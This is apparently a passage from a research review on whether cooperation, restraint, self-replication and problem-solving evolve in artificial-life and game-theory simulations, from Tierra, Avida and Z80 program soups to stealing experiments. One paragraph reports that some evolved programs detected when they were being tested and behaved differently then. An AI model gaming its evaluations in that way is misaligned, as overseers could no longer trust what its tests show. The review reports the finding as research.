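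A strategy called win-stay-lose-shift recovers from mistakes faster. It repeats its last move after earning T or R and switches after earning S or P, so two such players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. But it does badly against constant defectors because it keeps switching back to cooperation. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well across all the settings they tried. Tit-for-tat's two victories depended partly on which other strategies were entered.

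Evolving strategies don't always arrive at cooperation. In the simulations in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010), genes set the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of earlier play. The populations settled on cooperation or defection depending on settings that a programmer might choose for convenience: the mutation rate, the rate at which new individuals replaced old ones, and how much the players remembered.

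### Extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a simple strategy can force an unfair share of the payoffs on a partner who is free to respond, which had long seemed impossible. A player using such a strategy, called an extortioner, cooperates with a probability that depends only on the last round. In one example, that probability is 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only the partner defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and zero after mutual defection. Over many rounds, these probabilities make the extortioner's gain above the mutual-defection payoff three times its partner's. The partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it about 1.91 while the extortioner gets 3.73.

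A partner that evolves to raise its own score will evolve to submit to an extortioner, which looks bad for premise 4. But a successful strategy becomes common and then has to play against itself. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, pointed out that two extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff of 1 each, whereas two cooperators earn 3 each. They also studied a related strategy that holds every opponent's average payoff at 2. It beats win-stay-lose-shift head to head, by about 2.45 to 2, but still goes extinct in a mixed population because win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 from each other.

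The protection is weaker if the extortioner and its victim belong to different populations, as a host and its microbes do. Extortioners then never play each other, and *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that their prospects improve significantly. A simulated world with several species could give extortioners this advantage.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that selection within a single population tends to replace extortioners with "generous" strategies. A generous player cooperates fully with other cooperators. If its partner defects, both fall short of the full reward, and the generous player falls further short. It can't be too forgiving, because in a population of 100, selection can favour a strategy that replaces the generous one if the partner's shortfall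 is less than about half the generous player's. When Stewart and Plotkin let strategies mutate freely, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance.

That is probably the best theoretical support for premise 4 in repeated play. But the model assumes that each pair plays infinitely many rounds, which gives future rounds as much weight as possible. The result may not hold in a simulation where agents wander off or die after a few encounters.

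### Benefits that arrive late

Effort can take a long time to bring a benefit, even when no partner is involved. Selection has no foresight, so a mutation spreads because its carriers have already left more descendants, not because it will be useful later. A squirrel that buries nuts may know nothing about winter, but it descends from squirrels whose buried food got them through earlier ones. Selection can produce behaviour that looks far-sighted, provided the same delayed benefit has recurred often enough in the past.

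The benefit also has to return to the lineage that did the work. If an agent clears a field and unrelated newcomers take the harvest, a gene for clearing fields will decline however good the harvest is.

Even a benefit that does come back counts for less if it comes late. Biologists calculate how much less with the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = Σ e^(−*rx*) *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*)

Here *l*(*x*) is the chance of surviving to age *x*, *m*(*x*) is the number of offspring produced at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. The growth rate *r* is the value that satisfies the equation, and a type with a higher *r* outgrows its rivals. An offspring produced at age *x* therefore has a weight of e^(−*rx*) *l*(*x*). If the risk of death is a constant μ per step, the weight becomes e^(−(*r* + μ)*x*).

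Death matters because a dead agent can't collect. Growth matters because an offspring born early makes up a larger share of a small population and can start having offspring of its own. At a combined rate of 0.01 per step, the weights are as follows:

| Steps until the benefit arrives | Weight of the benefit | Benefit needed to repay a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
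| 500 | 0.007 | 148 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | about 22,000 |

An act that doubled its owner's reproduction 1,000 steps later would have almost no effect on what evolves.

But the rate isn't fixed. In a population of constant size, *r* is zero and only death discounts the future, while in a shrinking population *r* is negative and late offspring count for more. During a boom, selection favours agents that reproduce quickly over agents that invest.

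Inheritance can also carry a benefit past its owner's death. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) describes a simulation in which a newborn appears directly behind its parent and receives a fixed amount of the parent's resources. If descendants keep using a good site or a store of food, the benefit lasts until the family loses the site or store to others, which may take much longer than one lifetime.

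### Resources that everyone shares

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the third case its usual name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Someone who takes more from a common pasture keeps the whole gain, while everyone who uses the pasture shares the damage. Each user therefore has a reason to take too much, and together they may ruin the pasture.

Discounting makes this worse. Suppose food regrows by 10% of whatever is left at each step. An agent with a patch to itself that leaves one unit uneaten gains 0.1 units at every later step. At a discount rate of 0.01, these gains are worth about 0.1/0.01, or 10 units now, so leaving the unit is much better than eating it. If ten agents share the regrowth equally, the agent that left the unit gets only 0.01 units per step, worth about 1 unit now, so it breaks even. With more than ten agents, it loses. This calculation is optimistic, because a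 rival may eat the unit that was left.

Restraint can therefore evolve only if the resource regrows quickly relative to the discount rate and few others have access to it. It would help if some of those others were relatives, since their share of the regrowth counts partly as a gain for the individual that holds back.

### A world that is never reset

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) looked for this kind of restraint in evolving neural agents. Their world was a grid of 400 by 200 cells with a limit of 1,000 agents. Food grew faster towards one edge of the map. It grew mainly next to other food, so agents that stripped an area could leave it bare for a long time. A little food also appeared at random across the map, which made total collapse less likely.

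Each agent had a small neural network with some memory, saw the 15 by 15 square around it, and could move or stay still. It received no reward. It lost 0.025 units of energy per step, gained 1 from each piece of food, and could hold at most 3. An agent that kept its energy above a threshold for 140 steps produced a mutated copy of itself on the same cell. It died after 200 steps with too little energy, or at age 650 regardless of energy. The simulation ran for a million steps, and nobody refilled the food or restarted the population.

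These rules made restraint easier to evolve than it might have been. Since energy is capped at 3 and births depend on time spent above a threshold, an agent gains no extra offspring by eating far more than it needs. Restraint can also benefit an agent within its own lifetime. On the most fertile part of the map, an empty cell beside food has a 0.2% chance of filling at each step, so about 13 such cells would feed one agent indefinitely.

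In the run that Hamon and colleagues analysed most closely, food was abundant at first, and fast-moving agents multiplied and ate most of it. After about 200,000 steps, a second type became common, which stayed beside a patch of food and waited for it to spread. The two types then coexisted. The map was still mostly bare, with a few surviving patches in the corners, so the tragedy of the commons had already happened in parts of this world.

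To check whether the stationary agents were holding back, the researchers sampled 50 evolved agents and placed each alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. They divided the time into 20-step windows, took the windows in which the agent could see food, and measured greediness as the share of those in which it ate. Nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. Each comparison used a 5% significance level, so chance might account for two or three of the nine, but probably not all of them.

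Hamon and colleagues then let the agents reproduce in the test worlds, so each agent soon had others around it. Average consumption rose. After an initial rush, though, the groups slowed down again, and their members spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

The result was fragile, with lasting restraint in only one of five runs. The researchers had to tune the settings to get a stable world, and even then the population collapsed in three runs. In the other surviving run, the agents destroyed nearly all the patches, lived on scattered food, and showed restraint only in brief episodes.

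It is also unclear whether this restraint was cooperation. An agent beside a patch may be saving food for itself, with any benefit to its neighbours being incidental. Or it may be leaving food for its offspring, which start life on the same cell. Hamon and colleagues raised kin selection as a possible explanation and left it for future work. Scattering newborns at random across the map could test this by showing whether the restraint disappears.

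### Discount factors and resets

In reinforcement learning, the designer usually sets the horizon directly. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now counts γ^*k* times its value, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37 and one 1,000 steps away about 0.00004, nearly the same as in the table above. To make agents more patient, a designer can raise γ to 0.999, which increases the weight at 1,000 steps to 0.37. Selection has no such setting, and the discount depends on how fast agents die and multiply. Hamon and colleagues still influenced it indirectly by choosing a maximum age, since none of their agents could live long enough to collect a benefit 1,000 steps away.

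Designers also tend to split training into episodes and reset the world to its starting state after each one. An agent that eats the last food just before a reset suffers no consequences, even with a higher γ, because the damage doesn't carry over to the next episode. Hamon and colleagues saw overeating nearly wipe out the food, which then gave restraint an advantage. They argue that this sequence could not have appeared in training with resets. They add that self-interested reinforcement learners in similar worlds have overused shared resources unless they had additional protection against exploiters, such as punishment or reputation.

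If agents trained by reinforcement learning behave patiently, then, some of their patience comes from a number that the designers typed in.

### When premise 4 holds

Running a simulation for longer gives selection more time to find a strategy, but it doesn't lengthen the horizon that premise 4 requires. If agents die and multiply as fast as before, a benefit 1,000 steps away keeps the same tiny weight, even in a run of a billion steps. Longer lives, slower turnover and inherited territory would do more to lengthen the horizon.

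Reciprocity also requires agents that can respond to what a particular partner did. The agents in Hamon and colleagues' world could see how many others were nearby but not which ones, and Bejjani and colleagues' agents had no memory. Neither population was likely to evolve tit-for-tat, however long its members lived side by side.

Premise 4 is most plausible for agents that often meet the same few partners, can react to how those partners behaved, and live long enough, or leave enough to their offspring, for their own lineage to benefit. Even then, cooperators need some way to get started among defectors.

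## Can replication and problem-solving arise from random programs?

The agents in Hamon and colleagues' world didn't have to discover how to reproduce, because the simulation copied any agent that kept its energy up for long enough. In other experiments the organisms are computer programs, and a program leaves descendants only if its own instructions copy it into another part of the computer's memory. Early experiments of this kind started from a human-written program, while later ones start from random bytes.

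### Tierra: a hand-written ancestor

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions, where programs compete for processor time and memory. Ray wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor. It finds markers at its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Once its descendants have filled most of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, although programs that make errors are deleted sooner. Random changes to the memory and mistakes in copying provide variation.

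Besides supplying the ancestor, Ray designed a language for programs to evolve in. He expected ordinary machine code to evolve badly, since almost any change breaks it. His language has only 32 instructions, and a jump leads to the nearest matching pattern of code instead of a numbered address. Programs can't overwrite each other's memory, but they can run each other's code.

Parasites soon exploited this. One mutation turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying routine, which could still reproduce by running the routine of a nearby host. Hosts of 79 instructions evolved some resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that overcame this resistance. "Hyper-parasites" captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to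 copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct, which left populations of close relatives. Programs then appeared that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, followed by cheaters that slipped in between them.

This supports part of premise 3, because the programs created new problems for each other that Ray had not written into the system. Parasitism also preserved variety. Ray started a community with hosts of 20 different sizes and no mutation, and eight sizes remained after 30 million instructions. In a run that also included one kind of parasite, 16 remained, including the parasite.

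But Tierra's programs got better only at being copied. A companion paper, *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that evolution made the copying method up to 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions. Tierra gave no advantage to a program that could do arithmetic or logic unless that helped it reproduce.

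### Avida: rewards for simpler steps

A later system, Avida, gives programs other problems to solve. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how a complicated ability evolves. They rewarded programs for performing nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever their bits match. The programs had only one logic instruction, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. EQU requires at least five uses of this instruction, and the shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

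Each population began with 3,600 copies of a hand-written program that could replicate but performed no logic. Performing a function made a program run faster, by a factor of 2 for the simplest functions and 32 for EQU, so it could copy itself sooner. The runs lasted about 16,000 generations, measured at the ancestor's speed. The researchers varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
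|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of removing the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no particular function was an essential step. When none of the simpler functions earned a reward, EQU never evolved, even though those populations produced more variants on average (about 21.5 million, against 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards).

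The ancestry of one successful population helps explain the difference. Its first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those 35 also contributed to simpler functions. Selection had kept those 22 because they were already useful. But the mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the successful program, it could no longer perform EQU.

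Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding intermediate steps. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps to be useful. This is a good answer to the question of how complex organs evolve, but it supports premise 5, that researchers need to design very little, less well. In Avida, people chose the nine functions and doubled the reward for each extra logic operation a function required. Without those rewards, the simulated world itself would have to make the intermediate steps worthwhile.

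### Replicators without an ancestor

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) drops the hand-written ancestor. Its main experiment starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. The programming language has ten instructions, and most byte values do nothing. In each round, or epoch, the system joins random pairs of programs end to end, runs the combined code and splits the result back into two programs. It never scores, adds or removes programs. A program spreads only if running the combined code writes its bytes over its partner's.

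Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. The researchers detected this mainly by compressing the contents of the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes.

To check whether replicators were present by luck at the start, the researchers also did 1,000 runs of only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three. When they planted a working replicator in the soup, it took over in 22% of equally short runs. Together, these results suggest that fewer than 2% of soups contained a replicator at the start. Mutation wasn't essential either, since replicators took over in about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings. In most cases, then, replicators arose because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

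Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and nearly every run produced replicators within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions, although a replicator planted in the soup often took over. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version of it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think the length of the shortest replicator strongly affects whether replicators arise, though other factors probably matter too.

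The soup started with some of the parts needed for replication. The language in the main experiment has two instructions that copy a byte and two that make loops, but a combination that copied a whole program had to arise by chance. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points to another built-in part, the fixed interpreter that determines what each instruction does. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes earlier work in which John Koza also found self-replicating programs by random search, in the language Lisp.

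### Combining replication with arithmetic

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave such programs problems to solve. The programs ran on a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor that *Computational Life* also used. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to calculate a square by repeated addition.

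The experiment begins with 2^19, or 524,288, random programs of 32 bytes each. They occupy 32 separate grids, or niches, and each niche has its own polynomial to evaluate. Eighteen polynomials are linear, such as 2*n*, ten are quadratic, such as *n*² + *n*, and four are cubic, such as *n*³. Each epoch works as follows:

1. Every program has a 1 in 64 chance that the system replaces one of its bytes at random.
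2. The system pairs programs up. The partner is usually a neighbour in the same niche, but 5% of the time it can come from any niche.
3. The system tests the first program in each pair on three different whole numbers from 0 to 15. Answers wrap round at 256, because the Z80 stores them in a single byte.
4. If all three answers are correct, the chance that the pair interacts rises from 0.3 to 1, minus a deduction for running time.
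5. If the pair interacts, the system joins the two programs, runs the code and splits the result, as in the earlier soup.

In Avida, a correct answer speeds up a program that already knows how to copy itself. Here, a correct answer only gives the program more chances to interact, and its own code has to do the copying. A program that solves its polynomial but can't replicate will disappear when a replicator overwrites it. Over a million epochs, replication and correct arithmetic consistently evolved in the same programs.

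The first replicators to spread, which Cicala and colleagues call Load–Push, used one instruction to load two bytes and another to push them into the partner's memory. They had no loop, so they had to repeat these two instructions until they had copied everything, which took up all 32 bytes. As Load–Push programs spread, they displaced programs that could do arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell.

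The Load–Push replicators were later replaced by a more compact type that uses LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. One working version needs only four bytes, leaving 28 for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose after this type took over. It also survives mutation better, because most changes fall outside the few bytes that do the copying. It therefore replaced Load–Push even in runs without tasks, but tasks sped up the replacement. A compact replicator could acquire a solution in its spare bytes and then interact more often.

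LDIR, an instruction designed by the Z80's engineers, made replication much easier. To see how much depended on it, the researchers disabled it and two related instructions. The populations then evolved a replicator based on LDD, which copies one byte at a time and so requires a loop. One working version takes 11 bytes. The LDD replicator spread much more slowly, and it replaced Load–Push consistently only when there were tasks to solve. Without tasks, the replacement was still incomplete after ten million epochs. A lack of opportunities to interact can't explain this, since every selected pair interacted in the runs without tasks.

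Increasing the deduction for running time did not change how often solutions appeared, but it led to programs that stopped as soon as they had an answer. A successful program's chance of interacting is 1 − *Ck*/512, where *k* is the average number of instructions it runs per test, up to a limit of 512, and *C* sets the size of the deduction. The researchers tried eight values of *C* from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs at each.

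A minority of programs evolved to behave differently during tests. The input unintentionally signaled when a test was running, because the memory location that holds it is always zero during an interaction but nonzero 15 times out of 16 in a test. Some programs stopped early only when the input was nonzero, and some skipped the copying, which is useless during a test.

### Why isolated populations failed

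The most important result for the survival argument came from changing how the population was divided:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All 524,288 programs on one task, with a pass-or-fail test | At most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest |
| The same, with more reward for closer answers | No significant difference |
| 32 niches with no exchange | Only linear tasks |
| 32 niches, with 5% of partners drawn from the whole population | Linear tasks in most runs, each quadratic in roughly half, and each cubic in 4–7% |
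| 32 niches, with 50% of partners drawn from the whole population | Significantly fewer tasks than at 5% |

The isolated populations had 32 times as many programs working on each task as a single niche did, but they still did worse than the linked niches in almost every comparison between runs. Cicala and colleagues relate this to the "objective paradox", in which selecting directly for a difficult goal prevents a population from reaching it.

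The failure of the graded reward is weaker evidence against incremental rewards than it looks, because the increments were poorly matched to the problem. The system rewarded programs for getting numerically closer to the right answer, whether or not they had evolved a useful part of the method. Suppose the target is *n*³. Averaged over the 16 possible inputs, a program that always answers 0 is off by about 47, while one that computes *n*² is off by about 51. Before any deduction for running time, the first program has about a 0.74 chance of interacting and the second about 0.72, even though the second already has a multiplication loop that could help it calculate a cube.

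The linked niches avoid this problem. A program that computes *n*² gets the full reward in the niche for *n*², so it can multiply there, and some of its descendants may then spread to the niche for *n*³. Avida's rewards for simpler functions helped its programs in essentially the same way. Both experiments suggest that selection needs useful intermediate steps, and that a larger population or a smoother score may not replace them.

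People may also be bad at choosing the steps. Cicala and colleagues gave every niche the same task and moved on to the next task once any program had solved it. The obvious order, starting with *n*, *n*² and *n*³, worked poorly. A sequence that ran from 2*n* through *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n* to the cubics did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks. The researchers had found that sequence by tracing the ancestry of successful programs in the linked niches. The ancestry records show only the last solved niche a lineage came from, which may not be where its useful code evolved. But the sequence worked well when the researchers imposed it, which suggests that at least some of the steps were useful.

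Selection found that order in the linked niches without a designer specifying it, which supports the survival argument. However, the designers did supply the steps, which were 32 closely related tasks of increasing difficulty, along with a separate place to work on each and a suitable rate of exchange.

Programs also solved tasks less often when they had to evolve replication. When the system made perfect copies for them, they solved each quadratic task in more than 96% of runs on average, compared with roughly 50–60% when they had to evolve replication. For the cubic tasks, the figures were 21–31% and 4–7%. Evolved replication led to solutions by a wider variety of routes, but this didn't produce more solutions. A built-in copying operation is therefore a very useful shortcut if the aim is to get capable programs.

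### From polynomials to intelligence

In an extended experiment with 64 niches, the best program to evolve computed *n*⁶ + *n*² + *n* in only 32 bytes. Storing each power of *n* separately would have taken too much space, so the program calculated the answer by repeated multiplication, as *n*(1 + *n*(1 + *n*⁴)). It also used its own copied bytes as a list of places to jump to, so the same bytes served as both instructions and data.

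Even so, this program evaluates one fixed formula for 16 possible inputs. General intelligence requires an agent to cope with unfamiliar situations, but this program would keep evaluating the same polynomial if the task changed to another. The tests never reveal the correct answer, so a program has nothing to learn from during its lifetime, and adaptation has to come from changes in its descendants. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple and all of one kind, that 32 bytes limit how complex a solution can become, and that the programs cannot work on a task together.

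Competition for space didn't make the programs' tasks harder either, because the polynomials stayed the same however good a program's rivals became. Tierra's programs did create new problems for one another, but those problems were always about getting copied.

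## Has cooperation evolved in simulations that do not reward it?

The programs in Cicala and colleagues' soup competed for space, but they had no resource to share or steal. Simulations of cooperation usually add such a resource by having agents play a game and giving them offspring according to their scores.

In *Emergence and Stability of Self-Evolved Cooperative Strategies using Stochastic Machines*, Kuan and Salecha (2020) evolved populations of 20 agents that each played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. An agent's total score could affect whether it reproduced and whether it survived. The researchers compared several selection schemes, with 30 runs of each. Cooperation emerged consistently when only the highest scorers survived, mostly through strategies that punish defection. When survival was random, cooperation failed to dominate, even if only the highest scorers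 reproduced. However, the researchers designed the repeated play and chose to make survival depend on score.

### A soup in which programs can steal

*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) removes the score and starts with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each. As in the earlier Z80 soup, programs reproduce only by overwriting their partners.

In each epoch, every program receives 24 units of energy, and it can store up to 255. The system then pairs it with another program, either a random member of the population (the well-mixed version) or one of its four neighbours on a grid (the local version). The two share a 64-byte loop of memory and run at the same time, so each can read or overwrite the other. Each instruction uses one unit of energy. At each step, a program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with 200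 units initially runs about four times as fast as one with 50. At the end of the epoch, the system cuts the loop in half, and each half keeps its remaining energy.

The researchers added an instruction called STEAL. It takes δ units from the partner but gives the thief only 0.8δ, so a fifth of the stolen energy disappears. Suppose that δ is 16, that copying costs 11 units, and that a thief steals once. One encounter then changes a program's energy as follows:

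| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Doesn't steal** | 24 − 11 = 13 | 24 − 11 − 16 = −3 |
| **Steals** | 24 − 11 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 24 − 11 − 16 + 12.8 = 9.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because 25.8 > 13 > 9.8 > −3. Stealing gains a program 12.8 units whatever its partner does, yet two programs that steal from each other each end up 3.2 units worse off than two that don't. The figure of 11 comes from the length of an efficient hand-written replicator. If copying uses more units, all four payoffs fall by the same amount, so the dilemma remains.

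In the notation used earlier, a program that refrains from stealing gives up *c* = 12.8 to spare its partner a loss of *b* = 16, so *b*/*c* is only 1.25. If energy translated directly into offspring, programs that steal would take over a well-mixed population. Clustering on a grid wouldn't prevent this either, because the rule for networks requires a ratio above 4 when each program has four neighbours.

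### How rare did stealing become?

Jha and colleagues ran these populations for six million epochs. Replicators emerged from the random bytes. In well-mixed populations, stealing settled at low levels at every size of theft they tested, and also when programs could set the size themselves. The programs had no regular partners and no memory of earlier encounters, so reciprocity and reputation cannot explain the low levels of stealing.

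Low levels of stealing might just mean that the instruction is hard to evolve. Only about one random program in 2,000 contains the two consecutive bytes that make up STEAL, and mutations can easily break it. The researchers therefore switched mutation off and planted working replicators in 1% of a random soup and STEAL in an independently chosen 1%. Programs that steal spread beyond their initial 1% but stayed below 20% of the population. Stealing also fell sharply when δ rose from 16 to 32.

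One explanation for the limit is starvation. Suppose a thief steals every time it copies a byte, and let α be the fraction of stolen energy it keeps. Each step then uses up 1 + (1 − α)δ units of the pair's energy. If the pair has only the 48 units it has just received, the thief runs out before it can copy 11 bytes when

48 < 11 × [1 + (1 − α)δ]

With α = 0.8, the right-hand side is 46.2 at δ = 16 and 81.4 at δ = 32. A thief can barely finish copying at δ = 16 and starves at δ = 32, which fits the drop in stealing.

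A larger experiment fits this explanation badly. The researchers made STEAL a single byte, so that it would evolve more easily, and ran ten well-mixed populations for each combination of four values of α and six values of δ, from 4 to 64. The middle column below applies the starvation condition to those values:

| Fraction of stolen energy kept (α) | Sizes of theft at which thieves should starve | Average share of thieves |
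|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 of 6 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 5 of 6 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 4 of 6 | 21% |
| 0.95 | 0 of 6 | 20% |

Thieves were about equally common whether the condition for starvation was met in nearly every case or in none. Larger thefts didn't consistently reduce their numbers. Averaged over α, their share was 11% at δ = 4, 31% at 16, 8% at 24 and 30% at 64. The condition ignores energy saved from earlier epochs, which may have kept some thieves alive.

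Jha and colleagues conclude that wasteful stealing can't explain the result by itself, and the table supports them. It also shows that thieves remained fairly common once STEAL was easy to evolve. About 12% of random programs would contain any given byte, so selection at best limited theft in these runs.

### Robbing one's own offspring

In these experiments, "cooperation" means only that a program doesn't steal while it replicates. It can still destroy its partner, as the researchers acknowledge.

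One recorded encounter shows how a non-stealing program can replace a thief. The non-stealing program started with 200 units of energy and the thief with 157. After the thief stole once, the other program overwrote the thief's first STEAL instruction. The thief then stole again, which left it ahead by 179 to 165. Later, the thief ran into an instruction that made it halt, and the other program copied itself over all 32 of the thief's bytes. The new copy kept the thief's remaining 177 units, including energy stolen from the copy's parent.

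This inheritance suggests a simpler reason not to steal. If a program is going to overwrite its partner, its offspring will soon inherit the partner's energy. Stealing 16 units would give the parent 12.8 but leave its offspring with 16 fewer, a combined loss of 3.2. Not stealing would then be a form of parental care and would not benefit the original partner.

Stealing energy can still benefit a program if the energy arrives in time to help it run faster and overwrite its partner first.

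### Changing the order of events

Jha and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model, which randomly pairs 1,000 agents that each either always cooperate or always defect. Each agent starts with 10 units of energy. Two paired cooperators gain 2 units each, and two paired defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector is paired with a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2.

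One agent in each pair then replaces the other's strategy with its own. Its chance of being the one to do so equals its share of the pair's energy. Energy stays in place when the strategy changes, so the new copy inherits what the loser had. The researchers changed only the order of these events:

| Order of events | Which strategy takes over |
|---|---|
| Play, then use energy to choose the winner, then copy | Defection |
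| Use energy to choose the winner, then play, then copy | Cooperation |
| Use energy to choose the winner, then copy, then play | Cooperation |

The order matters from the first encounter between a cooperator and a defector. Each has 10 units beforehand, so they have an even chance of winning if the winner is chosen before they play. If the winner is chosen after play, the cooperator has 8 units and the defector has 13.5, which gives the defector a 63% chance.

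When copying comes before play, it also produces assortment. The agents are paired at random, but one becomes a copy of the other before they play, so cooperators never play with defectors.

In the second order, cooperators play against defectors, so there is no assortment in the usual sense. But the winner's lineage gets the energy of both agents. If a cooperator has already won the right to copy itself, its new copy inherits whatever the defector takes from it. A mixed pair gains a total of 1.5 units of energy whoever wins, while two cooperators gain 4 and two defectors lose 1. Defectors therefore can't keep what they take from cooperators for their own lineage, and cooperators accumulate more energy for later contests.

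So cooperation can evolve here even when agents are no more likely to meet their own type, but its benefits still go disproportionately to copies of the cooperator. The result resembles the earlier finding that a network can favour or suppress cooperation depending on whether birth or death comes first.

The researchers then let agents inherit the order of events along with their strategy. An agent's energy determined its chance of imposing its order on an encounter. Cooperation took over when two defectors lost energy or gained none. When two defectors gained 1 unit each, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population but did not take over.

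It is less clear how well this model explains the Z80 programs. Stealing immediately speeds up a program, so it can affect which program copies the other, as it does in the order that favours defection. A program might also copy part of itself, steal, and then continue copying. Jha and colleagues leave open why cooperative programs were able to evolve from random bytes, and under what conditions programs would evolve the order that favours defection.

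### Uneven energy and shared tasks

Stealing stayed rare in both the well-mixed and local versions when every program received the same amount of energy. Pairing neighbours did make the programs more alike, and their code contained more complex repeated patterns.

The difference became much larger when some parts of the grid received more energy than others. Well-mixed populations survived, but only as simple replicators with little energy. Local populations kept far more energy, and the gap between the two averages was about nine times the typical variation between runs. Efficient replicators evolved first in the rich areas and then spread to poorer ones. Random pairing would have kept moving a lineage's energy and code between places with very different supplies, so its programs wouldn't have had steady conditions.

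In a further experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. Each program received a random number, to which it could add either a constant assigned to its location (the solo task) or its partner's number (the joint task, which took more instructions). Programs received free energy only when their reserves were low, and they solved more tasks when free energy was harder to get.

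The rewards for the two tasks formed another dilemma:

| | Partner solves joint task | Partner solves solo task |
|---|---|---|
| **Solves joint task** | 144 | 48 |
| **Solves solo task** | 168 | 120 |

Programs largely abandoned the solo task and solved the joint one. Stealing rose while they were evolving the more complex code, then fell. Local populations solved the joint task more often than well-mixed ones. But programs solved it much less often when they had to evolve their own way of passing their numbers to each other.

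This experiment does reward cooperation. The designers reward both programs for a joint solution, although they give a larger reward for exploiting a partner that provides a solution. The energy limit also reduces the advantage of exploitation. A program holding 111 units can store at most another 144, so it gains little or nothing extra from the 168-unit reward for exploiting its partner.

### What the designers chose

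Jha and colleagues write that "Nothing in our substrate is designed by hand". This is fair as a description of the programs' behaviour, because nobody wrote a strategy or gave points for not stealing, and fitness is endogenous in the main experiments. But the world the programs live in was at least partly designed by hand.

The researchers invented STEAL and made it wasteful because perfectly efficient stealing would have removed the dilemma. They also made speed depend on energy, and they chose a supply of 24 units after trying 12, 16, 24, 32 and 64. Programs starved before they could copy themselves when the supply was too low, and when it was too high they could get everything they needed from the environment, so social behaviour no longer mattered.

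Another of their experiments shows how much such rules can matter. They added a SHARE instruction that transfers energy without loss, and stopped supplying free energy to any program with more than 128 units. A program above that limit could then give some energy to its partner, qualify for another free portion, and perhaps get the donated energy back later. They tested one version in which the program with more energy always ran first, and another in which the system chose at random which program ran first.

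Programs used STEAL and SHARE more when energy determined which programs ran first, which is good evidence that selection was acting on these instructions. With δ fixed at 16, which of the two it favored depended on which program the system charged for each instruction. Stealing spread through much of the population when the system charged the program running the instruction, and sharing spread when it charged the program whose memory the instruction accessed.

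### Altruism and division of labour in Avida

*Selective Pressures for Accurate Altruism Targeting* (Clune, Goldsby and colleagues, 2011) examined helping more directly, using Avida experiments in which programs could help others at a cost to themselves. Programs could direct this help to relatives, to programs with very similar code, or to programs with a marker showing that they carried the gene for helping. Selection always favoured whichever available method most accurately directed help to carriers of that gene.

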